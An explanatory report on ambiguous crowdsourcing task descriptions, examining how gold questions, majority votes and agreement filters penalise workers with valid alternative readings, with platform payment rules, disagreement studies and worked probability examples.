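# Crowdsourcing tasks that can be read in several ways, and quality control that pays for only one reading

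## How a crowdsourced task is described, checked and paid for

Crowdsourcing means giving work to a large group of people through an open call, usually online and for pay. Much of this work is labelling, in which a worker records a judgement about a picture, a sentence or a pair of chatbot answers. Companies and researchers collect thousands of these judgements to train or test AI systems. Workers normally get a short written description of the task, which careful people can often interpret in more than one way. If whoever wrote the description checks the answers against only one interpretation, a worker who understood the task differently looks the same as one who did it badly, and may not get paid.

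*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey that draws on more than 250 papers, describes the basic arrangement. A person or organisation, called the requester, posts tasks on a platform, the website or company that connects requesters with workers. Workers do the tasks for pay, and the requester decides whether to accept the work and pay for it.

### One job from start to finish

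Suppose a requester has 100,000 photographs and wants to know which of them have people in them. The task description can be as short as "Does this picture contain a person? Answer yes or no." Nearly everyone will feel they understand this at once, but it doesn't specify whether to count a bronze statue of a general on a horse, a child's drawing of her family, or a film star on a bus shelter poster.

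On the broad reading of the question, all of these count, because each shows a person. On the narrow reading, only an actual human being who was in front of the camera counts, so the answer for the general, the family and the film star is "no". In this report, a reading is a way of understanding the task that a careful person could take from its description. A requester building a system to make cars brake for pedestrians wants the narrow reading, and one building a picture search engine may well want the broad one, but the description doesn't mention cars or search engines. Amazon's terms of use for its labelling marketplace, Mechanical Turk, required requesters to describe their tasks accurately. The six-word question would probably meet that requirement, because it is accurate even though it is incomplete.

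The requester then splits the job into items, each of which is one thing to label, in this case one photograph. Most items get the same label whichever reading the worker has in mind. For example, a packed football stand contains people and an empty beach does not. The bronze general is a borderline item, meaning one on which two readings of the task give different labels. Borderline items are easy to confuse with items that are merely hard to see. Two workers with exactly the same reading may disagree about whether a grey smudge at the far end of the beach is a swimmer or a post. A sharper photograph would resolve that disagreement, but not one about the bronze general.

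Each item goes to several workers, say five, because any one of them might make a mistake. For 100,000 items, that makes 500,000 answers. Mechanical Turk paid people a few cents at a time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. At two cents an answer, the job costs $10,000 before the platform's fee.

The requester then checks the answers for mistakes. In this report, a mistake is an answer that is wrong by the worker's own reading, such as a slip of the finger, a random click, or a missed pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Requesters mostly look for mistakes in two ways. They mix in gold questions, which are test items whose answers the requester has fixed in advance and uses to score workers. (Toloka's *Reviewing Performers' Responses*, a guide for requesters on that labelling platform, calls these "control tasks".) They also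 look at agreement, which is how often workers give the same label, either as a raw share or corrected for matches expected by chance. If a gold question shows a statue and the requester has fixed its answer as "no", a worker on the broad reading fails it without having made a mistake.

The requester now has five answers for each photograph and wants one. Combining several workers' answers on an item into a single label is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a majority vote. If three workers said "no" to the general and two said "yes", the label in the dataset is "no". That label becomes part of the ground truth, which everyone who later uses the dataset takes as correct. The term covers labels chosen by three workers out of five as well as those based on a laboratory measurement or an expert's verdict.

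But if the job includes 300 photographs of statues, and the same two workers said "yes" to nearly all of them, they share a reading of the task, because random clicking would not produce that pattern. A group of workers whose answers follow the same reading is a school of thought. A majority vote is taken separately on each photograph, so a requester who relies on it will not see the pattern.

The last step is payment, which the requester decides on after seeing the answers. On Mechanical Turk, for two decades the best-known crowdsourcing platform, the requester had up to 30 days to approve the work, which released the payment, or reject it, which meant refusing to accept and pay for it. *Approving and rejecting work*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advised requesters to set a short delay after which the site would approve the work automatically.

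Amazon gave two different accounts of when a requester should reject work. Its *FAQs* told workers that this might happen if the requester believed that the answer was wrong or that the worker had not followed the instructions. The AWS guide recommended rejection only for people "clearly putting in no effort", and called it inappropriate to penalise a worker for unclear instructions or an honest misinterpretation. By that standard, the worker who said "yes" to the bronze general should have been safe from rejection, but the guide was only advice. Amazon's terms disclaimed any responsibility for resolving disputes between workers and requesters, and a worker who objected could only write to the requester and hope for a change of mind.

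On Mechanical Turk, a requester who doubted a submission could withhold payment only by rejecting it, according to *Can I Decline a Worker's Submission Without Rejecting Their Work?* from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit people online. Rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of their past submissions that requesters had accepted. Requesters used that rate to decide who could take new tasks, so a rejection could also keep a worker from getting future jobs, as CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* warned. AWS told requesters that once a worker had a very high approval rate, they could approve all of that worker's submissions without checking every one.

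### Why requesters assume one right answer

Requesters who check work with gold questions, agreement scores or majority votes assume that each item has one right answer. If that assumption is false, they have no answer key to score against, and two workers can disagree without either being wrong.

Requesters had good practical reasons for adopting the assumption. They do not know who the workers are, and Daniel and colleagues attribute the need for checking to workers' "unknown or varied skills and motivations". Some workers do click at random, because it can pay well. At two cents an answer, a person who clicks "no" once a second makes $72 an hour, and is right half the time if half the photographs have people in them. A requester who pays for every answer, right or wrong, will attract more of this.

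The requester also can't check everything by hand. At five seconds a photograph, going through 100,000 of them takes about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, and in that time the requester could have labelled the photographs without hiring anybody. So the checking has to be automatic. A program can quickly compare a click with an answer key, but it can't determine why the worker clicked, because the worker submitted only a "yes" or a "no".

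Researchers built the same assumption into their theory. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveys the algorithms that decide which worker should get which task. It lists unambiguous task information among the general assumptions behind that research. If a description has only one reading, then a yes-or-no question about a clear photograph has only one right answer, and any worker who gives the other one has made a mistake. That conclusion depends on the description being unambiguous.

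Quality is also usually defined by the requester's expectations. Daniel and colleagues define it as the extent to which the results meet or exceed them. By this definition, a worker who carefully applied the broad reading has done low-quality work if the requester had the narrow one in mind, even if the requester never wrote it down. That is harsh on the worker, but it is a sensible thing for the requester to measure, because the team with the braking system can't use a dataset full of statues marked as people. Daniel and colleagues also say that the clarity and detail of the description affect the quality of the output, so they recognize the requester's share in this. The definition is meant to measure whether the requester can use the results. A requester who pays by it is also using it to decide whether the worker earned the money, which it was not meant to measure.

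### Who does this work in 2026

Most older accounts of crowdsourcing describe Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed permanently on September 30, 2026, after 21 years. Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Abdullahi (2026), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, put the workforce at more than 500,000 people and reported that the site had stopped taking new customers in July. Requesters had until October 30 to approve the last of the work, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). The site's rules still matter for understanding the research, because many of the experiments on crowdsourced labelling took place there.

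Other open marketplaces remain, where a requester posts a task and anyone who qualifies can take it. They include Yandex Tasks and Prolific, which began as a way for academics to find study participants. Toloka (2026) also still takes on freelancers, under terms that came into force in January.

Much labelling now goes through firms that recruit workers, instruct them and judge their work on behalf of clients who order the data. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers who produce training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported on Kenyan workers who still do underpaid labelling and moderation, and who have formed a Data Labelers Association to push back.

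Expert contractors are at the other end of the pay scale. AI laboratories want doctors, lawyers and engineers to write and grade answers in their own fields, and recruiters have advertised as much as $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages roughly $130 a day per contractor, so $400 an hour is probably not typical, unless most contractors work very few hours. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people in this tier as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and new graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find work.

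A lawyer asked which of two chatbot answers about a lease is better has much the same problem as the worker in front of the bronze general. "Better" could mean more accurate or more useful to a frightened tenant.

### Where requesters can still refuse to pay

Yandex Tasks has a rule close to Mechanical Turk's old one. According to Yandex's *See the result*, a help page for workers, the requester can decline a task if the worker did not follow the instruction, and the worker is not paid for a declined task. The worker can challenge the decision. If the worker had answered "yes" to a statue, the two sides would be arguing about whether that answer follows the instruction.

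According to its guidance as of 2024, Toloka let requesters choose between automatic acceptance and manual review. With automatic acceptance, the worker was paid on submitting an answer, regardless of the requester's later opinion of it. Toloka recommended this for simple tasks where several workers label each item. With manual review, the requester could reject an answer. Toloka's *You started a pool with manual review* told requesters to answer every appeal within nine days of the rejection.

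Prolific is stricter with requesters than Mechanical Turk is. *Who should I reject?* lists the valid grounds for rejection, and nearly all are signs that the person was not trying or was not genuine: failed attention checks, gibberish where the requester asked for a paragraph, or a finishing time three standard deviations faster than the average. It lists accuracy below a threshold set by the requester as an invalid ground. The requester may leave those answers out of the analysis but must still pay for them. Prolific therefore separates the decision to use an answer from the decision to pay for it, which Mechanical Turk combines, and this protects a worker with an unexpected reading rather well.

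Prolific also lets a requester ask people who have twice failed a fair comprehension check to "return" their submission. A comprehension check is a question about what the instructions mean, and a returned submission normally earns nothing. Prolific's *Submissions guide* says that many people would return their work voluntarily to avoid a rejection. A requester who wrote a comprehension check around the narrow reading, after a description that never mentioned statues, could presumably lose a careful worker this way, although Prolific might not consider the check fair.

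It is harder to say how common non-payment is across the industry. Fairwork, a research project that rates online work platforms, holds that clients should not be able to withhold pay for completed work, and that any rejection needs a clear and reasonable process (Fairwork, 2024). Fairwork (2023) named Prolific and Clickworker among six platforms that could show they paid on time for all completed work. Two years later, Fairwork (2025) found such evidence at seven of the 16 platforms it rated. It is unclear whether the other nine let clients refuse to pay, because a platform that submits no evidence gets the same score as one with a bad policy. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing* reports that 31 percent of the more than 750 workers Fairwork surveyed had at some time gone unpaid. That figure covers many kinds of freelancers and every cause of non-payment, so it does not measure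 how often requesters reject labels.

Contractors paid by the hour have no two-cent payment for a client to withhold, but they can lose their next assignment. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the workers' complaints.

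## Why careful workers read the same task differently, and how often

The bronze general was a borderline item because the requester asked about a "person" without mentioning likenesses, which a few more words would have fixed. Other task descriptions are clearly worded, but careful workers still read them differently because the requester hasn't said where a category ends or what the labels are for. Sometimes workers disagree because the item itself lacks information or because they have different background knowledge.

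### Where second readings come from

Linguists divide most ambiguous wording into syntactic, semantic and pragmatic ambiguity, and *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) applies that division to task descriptions. Syntactic ambiguity means that the grammar allows two structures, so a "blue toy box" is either a blue box of toys or a box of blue toys. Semantic ambiguity means that the grammar is clear but the meaning isn't. "Everyone painted a picture" could mean that the group produced one picture or several, and "person" in the photograph job is also semantically ambiguous. Pragmatic ambiguity depends on the situation. "Click the large button" is clear on a page with one large button but ambiguous on a page with two, so a requester who tests it only on the first kind of page won't notice the problem.

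A task description can also read well but be impossible to follow. Manam and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the latitude and longitude of Washington. This could mean the capital or the state, and in either case the worker has to pick a point inside it. Software can flag some wording of this kind. Asking workers whether a task is clear may not help much, because earlier research from the same group found that workers' opinions of a task's clarity did not necessarily predict how accurate the results would be. A worker who immediately thinks of the capital, for example, has no reason to call the task unclear.

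Workers can also differ when a category has no stated boundary. For *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia* (2021), researchers showed participants edits to Wikipedia articles and asked what kind of improvement each one made. A few participants used the category "citations added" for edits that only changed an existing citation, which is reasonable if nobody has ruled it out. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.59 for citations, 0.17 for clarifications and 0.02 for edits that made the point of view more neutral. The researchers suspected that Wikipedia's own policies on neutrality and clarity were ambiguous and that editors understood them differently. Many edits labeled as clarifications looked just like copy editing, because adding a small piece of information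 often makes a sentence clearer. That explanation is plausible, but a score of 0.02 can't confirm it, since people clicking at random would get about the same score.

Sometimes the requester doesn't say what basis workers should use for a judgement. *It's just a matter of perspective(s)* (2016) describes an experiment in which workers sorted 25 images into as many groups as they liked. 85 percent of them sorted by shape, 10 percent by colour and 5 percent by size. Even workers who chose the same basis made different numbers of groups, because some divided the images more finely than others. A worker who sorted by colour did nothing wrong, but the result would be useless to a requester who expected the images to be sorted by shape.

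An unstated purpose causes similar trouble. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts on the software that self-driving cars use to recognise their surroundings. One said that the guidelines asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining them, and people disagreed about whether someone on a scooter was one. The answer depends on what the car will do with the label, as does the right size for the box that a worker draws around an object. Another expert warned that boxes that are too small cause problems in collision avoidance, but a careful worker who doesn't know that the data is for this purpose may draw the tightest box possible.

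Workers notice this gap themselves. A machine learning expert told Saeeda and colleagues that workers often say they could do better work "if we knew what this was supposed to train for". The information may exist at the car maker and get lost before it reaches them. Another interviewee described requirements that pass through several companies and reach the workers "incomplete or altered".

Workers can also lack the context that would settle an item's label. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) studied a task about how one passage relates to the next, for instance as its cause or as a contrast to it. Workers saw the two passages with only a sentence or two on either side. In one extract from a novel, the narrator wonders why a man called Pianelli is so fascinated by a particular case, then remembers that he and someone called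 Vinca had never been close. A reader of the whole novel would know why the second thought follows the first, but a worker with only a few lines has to guess what these people are to each other. Two workers who guess differently will choose different labels even if they understand the instructions the same way.

Finally, workers fill gaps in a task description with what they know, which varies from worker to worker. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with nine Mechanical Turk workers about labelling hate speech in tweets. They often brought up free speech, and their definitions of hate speech depended on where they lived and on their culture. A worker who considers hate speech a crime will presumably draw the line in a different place from one who considers it nasty but protected opinion. Nine interviews are enough to show that this happens,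 but not how much it changes the labels.

Groups can also differ because an item has more than one good answer, rather than because they know different things. In *Citation Needed* (2019), Wikipedia editors and Mechanical Turk workers chose from eight reasons why a sentence might need a citation. Three workers labelled each of 166 sentences, and they agreed about 63 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance. They also largely agreed with the editors on sentences that needed a citation for historical, scientific or statistical claims, or for quotations. The two groups differed most over opinions, and the researchers found that those sentences contained several types of claim. If a sentence reports a historian's low opinion of a king, "historical" and "opinion" are both good answers, but the form accepted only one.

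### Readings, mistakes and matters of taste

Workers can disagree for reasons other than reading the task differently. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They trace bad labels to five sources and suggest remedies for each. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the photograph job.

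| Source | Definition | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The worker did not follow the instructions | A worker clicks "no" on a packed football stand | Retrain workers, give feedback or filter them out |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label | The bronze general | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information to settle the label | The grey smudge at the end of the beach | Process the data again or remove the item |
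| Subjectivity | The label depends on the worker's values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | The requester asks whether the person looks friendly | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | The label came from the wrong kind of person, or from no person | The requester wants human opinions, and a worker gets them from a chatbot | Filter out workers |

Most second readings of a task are cases of ambiguity, but the extract about Pianelli is a case of impossibility. Rewriting the instructions would not help workers with it, though giving them another page of the novel might.

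Errors in this scheme include slightly more than answers that are wrong by the worker's own reading. Suppose the instructions do say to ignore statues, and a worker skips that line and says "yes" to the general. The answer fits what the worker had in mind, but Harvey and colleagues would still call it an error, because no careful reader could take that meaning from the description. Their interviewees mostly thought of errors as honest ones, made by tired people or by people using shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text from a few keywords.

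The line between ambiguity and subjectivity is harder to draw. In principle, a disagreement is subjective if it remains after workers agree on what the question means. Two people can agree that a friendly-looking stranger is one they would ask for directions and still disagree about whether the man in a photograph looks friendly. This test is less useful for hate speech, because a worker's definition of the term may itself come from their values. Harvey and colleagues suggest the same remedies for ambiguity and subjectivity, which makes sense if the requester wants everyone to apply one standard. But if the requester wants to know what people find friendly, stricter instructions would remove the differences in judgment that the task is supposed to measure.

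Not every unusual answer is a valid reading. *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* argues that some items have only one acceptable answer and that some divergent answers are simply bad work, with a range of acceptable variation in between. That seems right for the photographs, where "yes" is acceptable for the general but not for an empty beach, even if the worker answered sincerely.

Misjudging why workers disagree can cost them their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others on managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. If the instructions were ambiguous, refusing payment wouldn't have improved the data, because the next workers would have had the same instructions.

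### Workers who share a reading

The two workers who said "yes" to nearly every statue both disagreed with the majority on the same kind of item. Researchers can search a finished set of answers for other groups of workers who disagree with the majority in the same way.

Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, studied a task where workers marked entities, meaning mentions of particular things such as people or places, in Wikipedia articles and tweets. They used an automated method to cluster workers with similar response patterns, a procedure they call "crowd-parting", and could then examine how each cluster had understood the task. Researchers often treat disagreement in this kind of work as noise, and remove it by filtering out workers or combining their answers. Clusters can show shared readings that are lost when all the answers are combined, and that can't be distinguished from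 a quirk in one worker's marks.

One study found clusters of workers with different but valid interpretations, some reading the category definitions conservatively and others liberally. In a tweet complaining that the White House has rejected a plan, for instance, a liberal worker might mark "White House" as a place, while a conservative one would leave it out because the tweet is about the people who work there. Neither worker has been careless, but a cluster alone doesn't prove this, since workers who mark nothing in order to finish quickly will also resemble one another. Someone has to judge whether a careful person could have given the cluster's answers.

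Kairam and Heer also compared the clusters with expert labels. They plotted the workers using principal components analysis, which compresses many answers into a few dimensions while keeping as much of the variation between workers as possible, and added the expert labels as a gold dot. No single cluster surrounded the dot in either the Wikipedia data or the tweets, and the clusters differed from the expert labels in systematic ways. The compression probably didn't cause these differences, because flattening a cloud of points can't move a dot from inside it to outside, though it can make a distant dot appear to be inside.

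The plots suggest that the experts interpreted the task in a way that no group of workers fully shared. This could happen if, say, the experts were strict about some categories and lenient about others, while each cluster of workers was either strict throughout or lenient throughout. A requester who used the experts' labels as gold questions would then have marked down workers in every cluster, though for different answers.

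Organisciak's doctoral dissertation on paid online tasks, *Design Problems in Crowdsourcing* (2015), found that different interpretations of instructions threaten the reliability and accuracy of the data even when workers are trustworthy and attentive, so a requester can't solve the problem just by hiring better people. It also found that a worker's accuracy on the first task in a set was a significant indicator of the worker's later performance. Workers who settle on a reading at the start and keep to it would produce this pattern, but careless workers would probably also start badly and carry on that way.

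But the dissertation also found that putting the instructions in a window that workers had to close before starting greatly improved the quality of their work. If the text was the same and only its position changed, some of the earlier trouble must have come from workers who hadn't taken the instructions in, and better wording would have done little for them.

### How much disagreement comes from readings

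The most detailed count comes from research on how passages of text relate to each other. Workers chose a phrase, such as "because", to link two passages, and each phrase stood for a type of relation. Yung and colleagues took 300 labels, which the same three workers had given to 100 items, and sorted the relations into 17 types. They then went through the labels one at a time and looked for the reason behind each disagreement.

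Of the 300 labels, 35 percent matched the label of at least one other worker. The researchers attributed 31 percent of the 300 to inherent ambiguity in the text, 11 percent to error, and 8 percent to the design of the task. They attributed the remaining 15 percent to what they call cognitive demands, where a worker missed a subtle cue or got lost in a complicated sentence. Among the 195 labels that matched nobody else's, inherent ambiguity accounts for 48 percent and error for 17 percent.

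In one ambiguous item, a man in a carriage or car lowers a window. The second passage describes heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. Two workers gave different but sensible answers. One focused on the start of the second passage and chose concession, meaning that the man opened the window even though it was raining. The other considered the whole passage and decided that the two things were happening at the same time.

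This is partly a second reading of the story and partly a second reading of the task, since the instructions evidently left workers free to decide how much of the passage to weigh. The 8 percent under task design is more clearly a second reading of the task. Some of the linking phrases sounded awkward even where the relation they stood for was correct. A worker who thought the job was to find a phrase that fitted the sentence would avoid them, while one who thought it was to identify the relation would not. If only this group counts as second readings of the task, they make up 12 percent of the disagreements. Including all of the inherent ambiguity raises the figure to 60 percent.

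The 11 percent for error is also less certain than it looks. Yung and colleagues classed a label as an error when they could find no justification for it themselves, without asking the workers for their reasons. They would have missed a random click that happened to be defensible, and would have counted a thoughtful answer they didn't understand as an error. All of the figures describe three people, each with strong habits. One chose "cause" for 23 percent of the items, while the other two most often chose different relations.

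In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had the labellers explain their own disagreements rather than guessing at their motives. The labellers read a Reddit comment in its thread, identified its main toxic implication, and answered questions about it, such as whom it was about and whether it concerned their behaviour or their nature. Three people labelled each comment, and for the English comments they were experts rather than crowd workers. Afterwards the labellers looked at one another's answers, corrected their own errors, and sorted the remaining differences into types.

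A disagreement was "orthogonal" if the experts' answers differed but were all correct at once. One comment discussed the earthquake in Turkey and President Erdogan's move away from secularism. One expert's answers were about harm to Muslim Turks, while the other two experts described bad behaviour by Erdogan or his government. The comment contained both, but the instructions asked only for the main one. A disagreement was "subjective" if the experts interpreted the comment itself differently but accepted the other interpretations as valid. For example, they differed over whether an attack on the Republican Party was aimed at the party, at Republicans in general, or at far-right Republicans who supported Trump.

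Orthogonal disagreements affected between 0 and 34 percent of comments, depending on the question, and subjective ones between 0 and 19 percent. When asked what kind of thing a comment implied, the experts gave identical answers for 38 percent of comments. Their differences were due to errors for 11 percent, orthogonal for 23 percent and subjective for 15 percent. Schouten and colleagues also combined each expert's answers into a sentence summarising the whole implication, and all three experts' sentences matched for only two of the 47 comments (4 percent).

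The experts could accept most of these differences. This is good evidence that very low agreement can coexist with careful work, but poor evidence about how common that is, because the researchers selected the 47 comments from 499. They included only comments on which the experts already agreed about the first few questions, including whether the comment was potentially toxic at all. The strongest disagreements may have been among the comments they left out. The experts were also judging their colleagues' answers just after reading them, and it is easier to call a colleague's answer valid than wrong.

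The interviews about driving data contain no such percentages. Saeeda and colleagues list 18 recurring types of labelling problem, and at least three of them (insufficient guidance, ambiguous instructions and not knowing the purpose) lead directly to different readings of a task. The list doesn't show what share of bad labels these problems cause, because the researchers included any problem that interviewees mentioned more than three times, and a problem mentioned often may still affect few labels. The interviewees were also mostly engineers, researchers and quality specialists, so the accounts of workers' confusion are largely second-hand. The interviews do establish that unclear descriptions trouble even well-funded projects where safety is at stake, and that longer guidelines don't solve the problem. One expert at a labelling company argued that workers should not have to read 140 pages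 to understand the guidelines.

A requester can't use any of these figures to predict what will happen on a different task. The studies counted different things, and their tasks had many possible answers, which leave more boundaries to disagree about than a yes-or-no question does. The mix of items matters even more. Suppose that two in five workers in the photograph job have the broad reading, that everyone slips on 2 percent of items, and that the requester scores all the answers by the narrow reading. With 300 statues among 100,000 photographs, the broad reading would account for about 6 percent of the answers scored as wrong. If the same workers answered the same question about 1,000 photographs from a museum, half of them of statues, it would account for over 90 percent.

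A requester who wants to know the share for a particular job therefore has to measure it on that job. One inexpensive way to start is to measure test-retest reliability by showing workers some of the same items again later. A worker who says "yes" to the general on Monday and again on Thursday probably didn't slip. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported this measure. One person Harvey's team interviewed seemed surprised by the idea: "Like, check over your own work?" Repeating items won't expose workers who consistently use a shortcut, such as labeling every review containing the word "great" as positive, so the requester still has to ask workers why they answered as they did.

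## What standard quality control does with a second reading

Requesters usually check a worker's answer against their own or other workers' answers, and rarely ask why the worker gave it. A careful worker who reads the task in the less common way can do badly on any of these checks, but which workers fail and what happens to the labels depend on the check.

Suppose a requester has 100 photographs from a museum and again asks whether each one contains a person. Thirty show living people, 30 show nobody, and 40 are borderline items that show statues. Reading A is the broad reading, on which a statue counts as a person, and reading B is the narrow one. This time the broad reading is more common, with 60 percent of workers holding A and 40 percent holding B. Each picture goes to five workers picked at random from a large pool, and nobody makes a mistake.

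### Gold questions

The requester scores each worker on the share of gold questions they answer correctly and uses that score to decide whether to keep them. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes putting these questions in a quiz before the job or hiding them among the ordinary items. If a worker does badly on the hidden questions, the platform typically discards everything that worker has submitted and has other workers redo those items.

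Suppose the requester uses 20 gold questions with the same mix as the batch, so that eight show statues, and sets the pass mark at 80 percent. If the gold answers follow A, a B reader gets the 12 clear pictures right and the eight statues wrong, and fails with 60 percent, only two correct answers more than random clicking would average. If the requester is building a braking system and the gold answers follow B, the A readers score 60 percent instead. The requester then excludes them even though they are the majority, because the quiz compares each worker only with the answer key.

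The requester might also leave statues out of the gold questions, perhaps because colleagues couldn't agree on the answers. Then everyone scores 100 percent and both readings go into the dataset. Both readings also go in if the gold questions include only a few statues, since a worker can get four questions out of 20 wrong and still pass.

Gold questions normally look like any other item, and workers don't learn how they did. With "visible gold", the requester shows workers the correct answer straight after they submit their own. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tried this on Mechanical Turk. They had workers draw a box around every human face in a photograph. The study used 140 photographs, each with one to 14 faces. A box's score was the area it shared with the correct box divided by the total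 area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero.

The average score was 73.7 percent without visible gold and 75.5 percent with one visible gold question for every four ordinary ones. A later version also showed workers their running score, paid bonuses for accuracy and blocked people who kept failing. It reached 79.3 percent. The other methods Hettiachchi and colleagues tried, including paying more for photographs with more faces, all scored below 73.7 percent.

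However, they had removed photographs with cartoon characters or statues beforehand, "to allow for definitive quality assessments", and they say they assumed a single objective answer for each task. The experiment is good evidence that feedback improves work when there is only one rule, but they didn't test what happens to a second reading. Feedback would probably help there too, since a B reader who says "no" to a statue and immediately sees "yes" marked as correct has learned the requester's rule from one picture. With hidden gold, the same worker would go on saying "no" and losing marks. Hettiachchi and colleagues also point out that workers can report a faulty gold answer only if they can see it.

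### Majority vote

A majority vote uses only the five answers to each picture and needs no answer key. On the 60 clear pictures in the museum batch, all five workers agree. On a statue, the label depends on how many of the five are A readers. The chance that exactly k of the five are A readers is C(5,k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose k workers from five.

| A readers among the five | Chance | Majority label for the statue |
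|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | Person |
| 4 | 0.259 | Person |
| 3 | 0.346 | Person |
| 2 | 0.230 | Not a person |
| 1 | 0.077 | Not a person |
| 0 | 0.010 | Not a person |

The first three rows add up to 0.683, so the majority follows A on about 68 percent of the statues and B on the rest. The finished dataset has about 27 statues labelled as people and 13 labelled as not people, and the two groups differ only in which workers happened to see them. No worker in the pool would have sorted the statues that way, and anyone who later tries to work out a rule from the labels won't find one.

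Hiring more workers helps only slowly. Even with 25 workers per picture, at five times the cost, the majority follows A on about 85 percent of statues. If the same five people label the whole batch, the labels are consistent, but there is a 32 percent chance that they all follow B.

The game Cropland Capture used majority agreement to score volunteers' answers. *Limitations of majority agreement in crowdsourced image interpretation* (Salk, Sturn and colleagues, 2016) analyses about 4.5 million answers that 2,738 volunteers gave on 165,439 satellite images and ground photographs. The game asked "Is there any cropland in the red box?", and volunteers could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". If at least 80 percent of the yes-or-no answers to a picture agreed, volunteers who matched them gained a point and those who gave the opposite answer lost one. Otherwise, "yes" and "no" both earned a point.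 "Maybe" never gained or lost a point. The top three players each week entered a draw for prizes such as phones and tablets.

Two specialists then checked 343 of the pictures, and the volunteers' majority answer differed from the expert verdict on 22 percent. The rate for the whole game was probably lower, because the researchers had deliberately included many difficult pictures in this sample. Many of the disagreements had nothing to do with second readings. Some volunteers, for example, confused pasture with cropland. The two specialists agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the pictures before they conferred.

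A second reading is a more convincing explanation for the pictures that showed only clouds, or nothing because the file was damaged. The designers wanted "maybe" for these, since nobody could tell what was on the ground. But the ones the researchers came across typically had many "no" answers, a moderate number of "maybes" and very few "yeses". Salk and colleagues suggest that many volunteers thought the question was about the image rather than the land. On that reading, "no" is a defensible answer, because a picture of a cloud shows no cropland.

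The scoring rule then gave "no" a point wherever it had a large enough majority, and a volunteer who gave the answer the designers wanted got nothing. The researchers think volunteers may have seen "no" earn points, come to regard it as correct, and so given it more often. They inferred all of this from the pattern of answers, without asking the volunteers. They found the blank images by chance, so it isn't clear how many there were. They suggest that asking about "the area bounded by the red box" might have produced more "maybes".

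### Filtering by agreement

Many requesters also use the majority label to judge workers. They score each worker by the share of that worker's answers that match the majority label, then compare the score with a cutoff.

In the museum batch, everyone matches the majority on the 60 clear pictures. On a statue, an A reader's own vote already counts towards A, so the majority follows A if at least two of the other four workers are A readers:

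1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ = 1 − 0.0256 − 0.1536 = 0.821

A B reader is in the majority if at least two of the other four are B readers:

1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 1 − 0.1296 − 0.3456 = 0.525

An A reader therefore matches the majority on about 93 percent of the 100 pictures (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.821), and a B reader on about 81 percent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.525). A cutoff of 85 percent falls between these rates, so on average it keeps the A readers and removes the B readers.

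Scores vary around these averages, so about 13 percent of B readers who labelled all 100 pictures would reach 85 percent by luck. With very few other B readers left in the pool, they would then match the majority on only about 61 percent of pictures, and a second round of filtering would almost certainly remove them. After that, the labels follow A on every statue and the remaining workers agree on everything. If the labels are for a braking system, the filter has removed everyone who was giving the right answers, although it looks to the requester as if it has removed the bad workers.

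Raw agreement has a well-known weakness, which is that people can agree by accident. Two workers who pay no attention and click "no" 99 percent of the time will agree on about 98 percent of pictures. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the usual corrections. For two workers, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, which the researchers used for the Wikipedia edits, so the two inattentive workers get about 0. Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works when some answers are missing.

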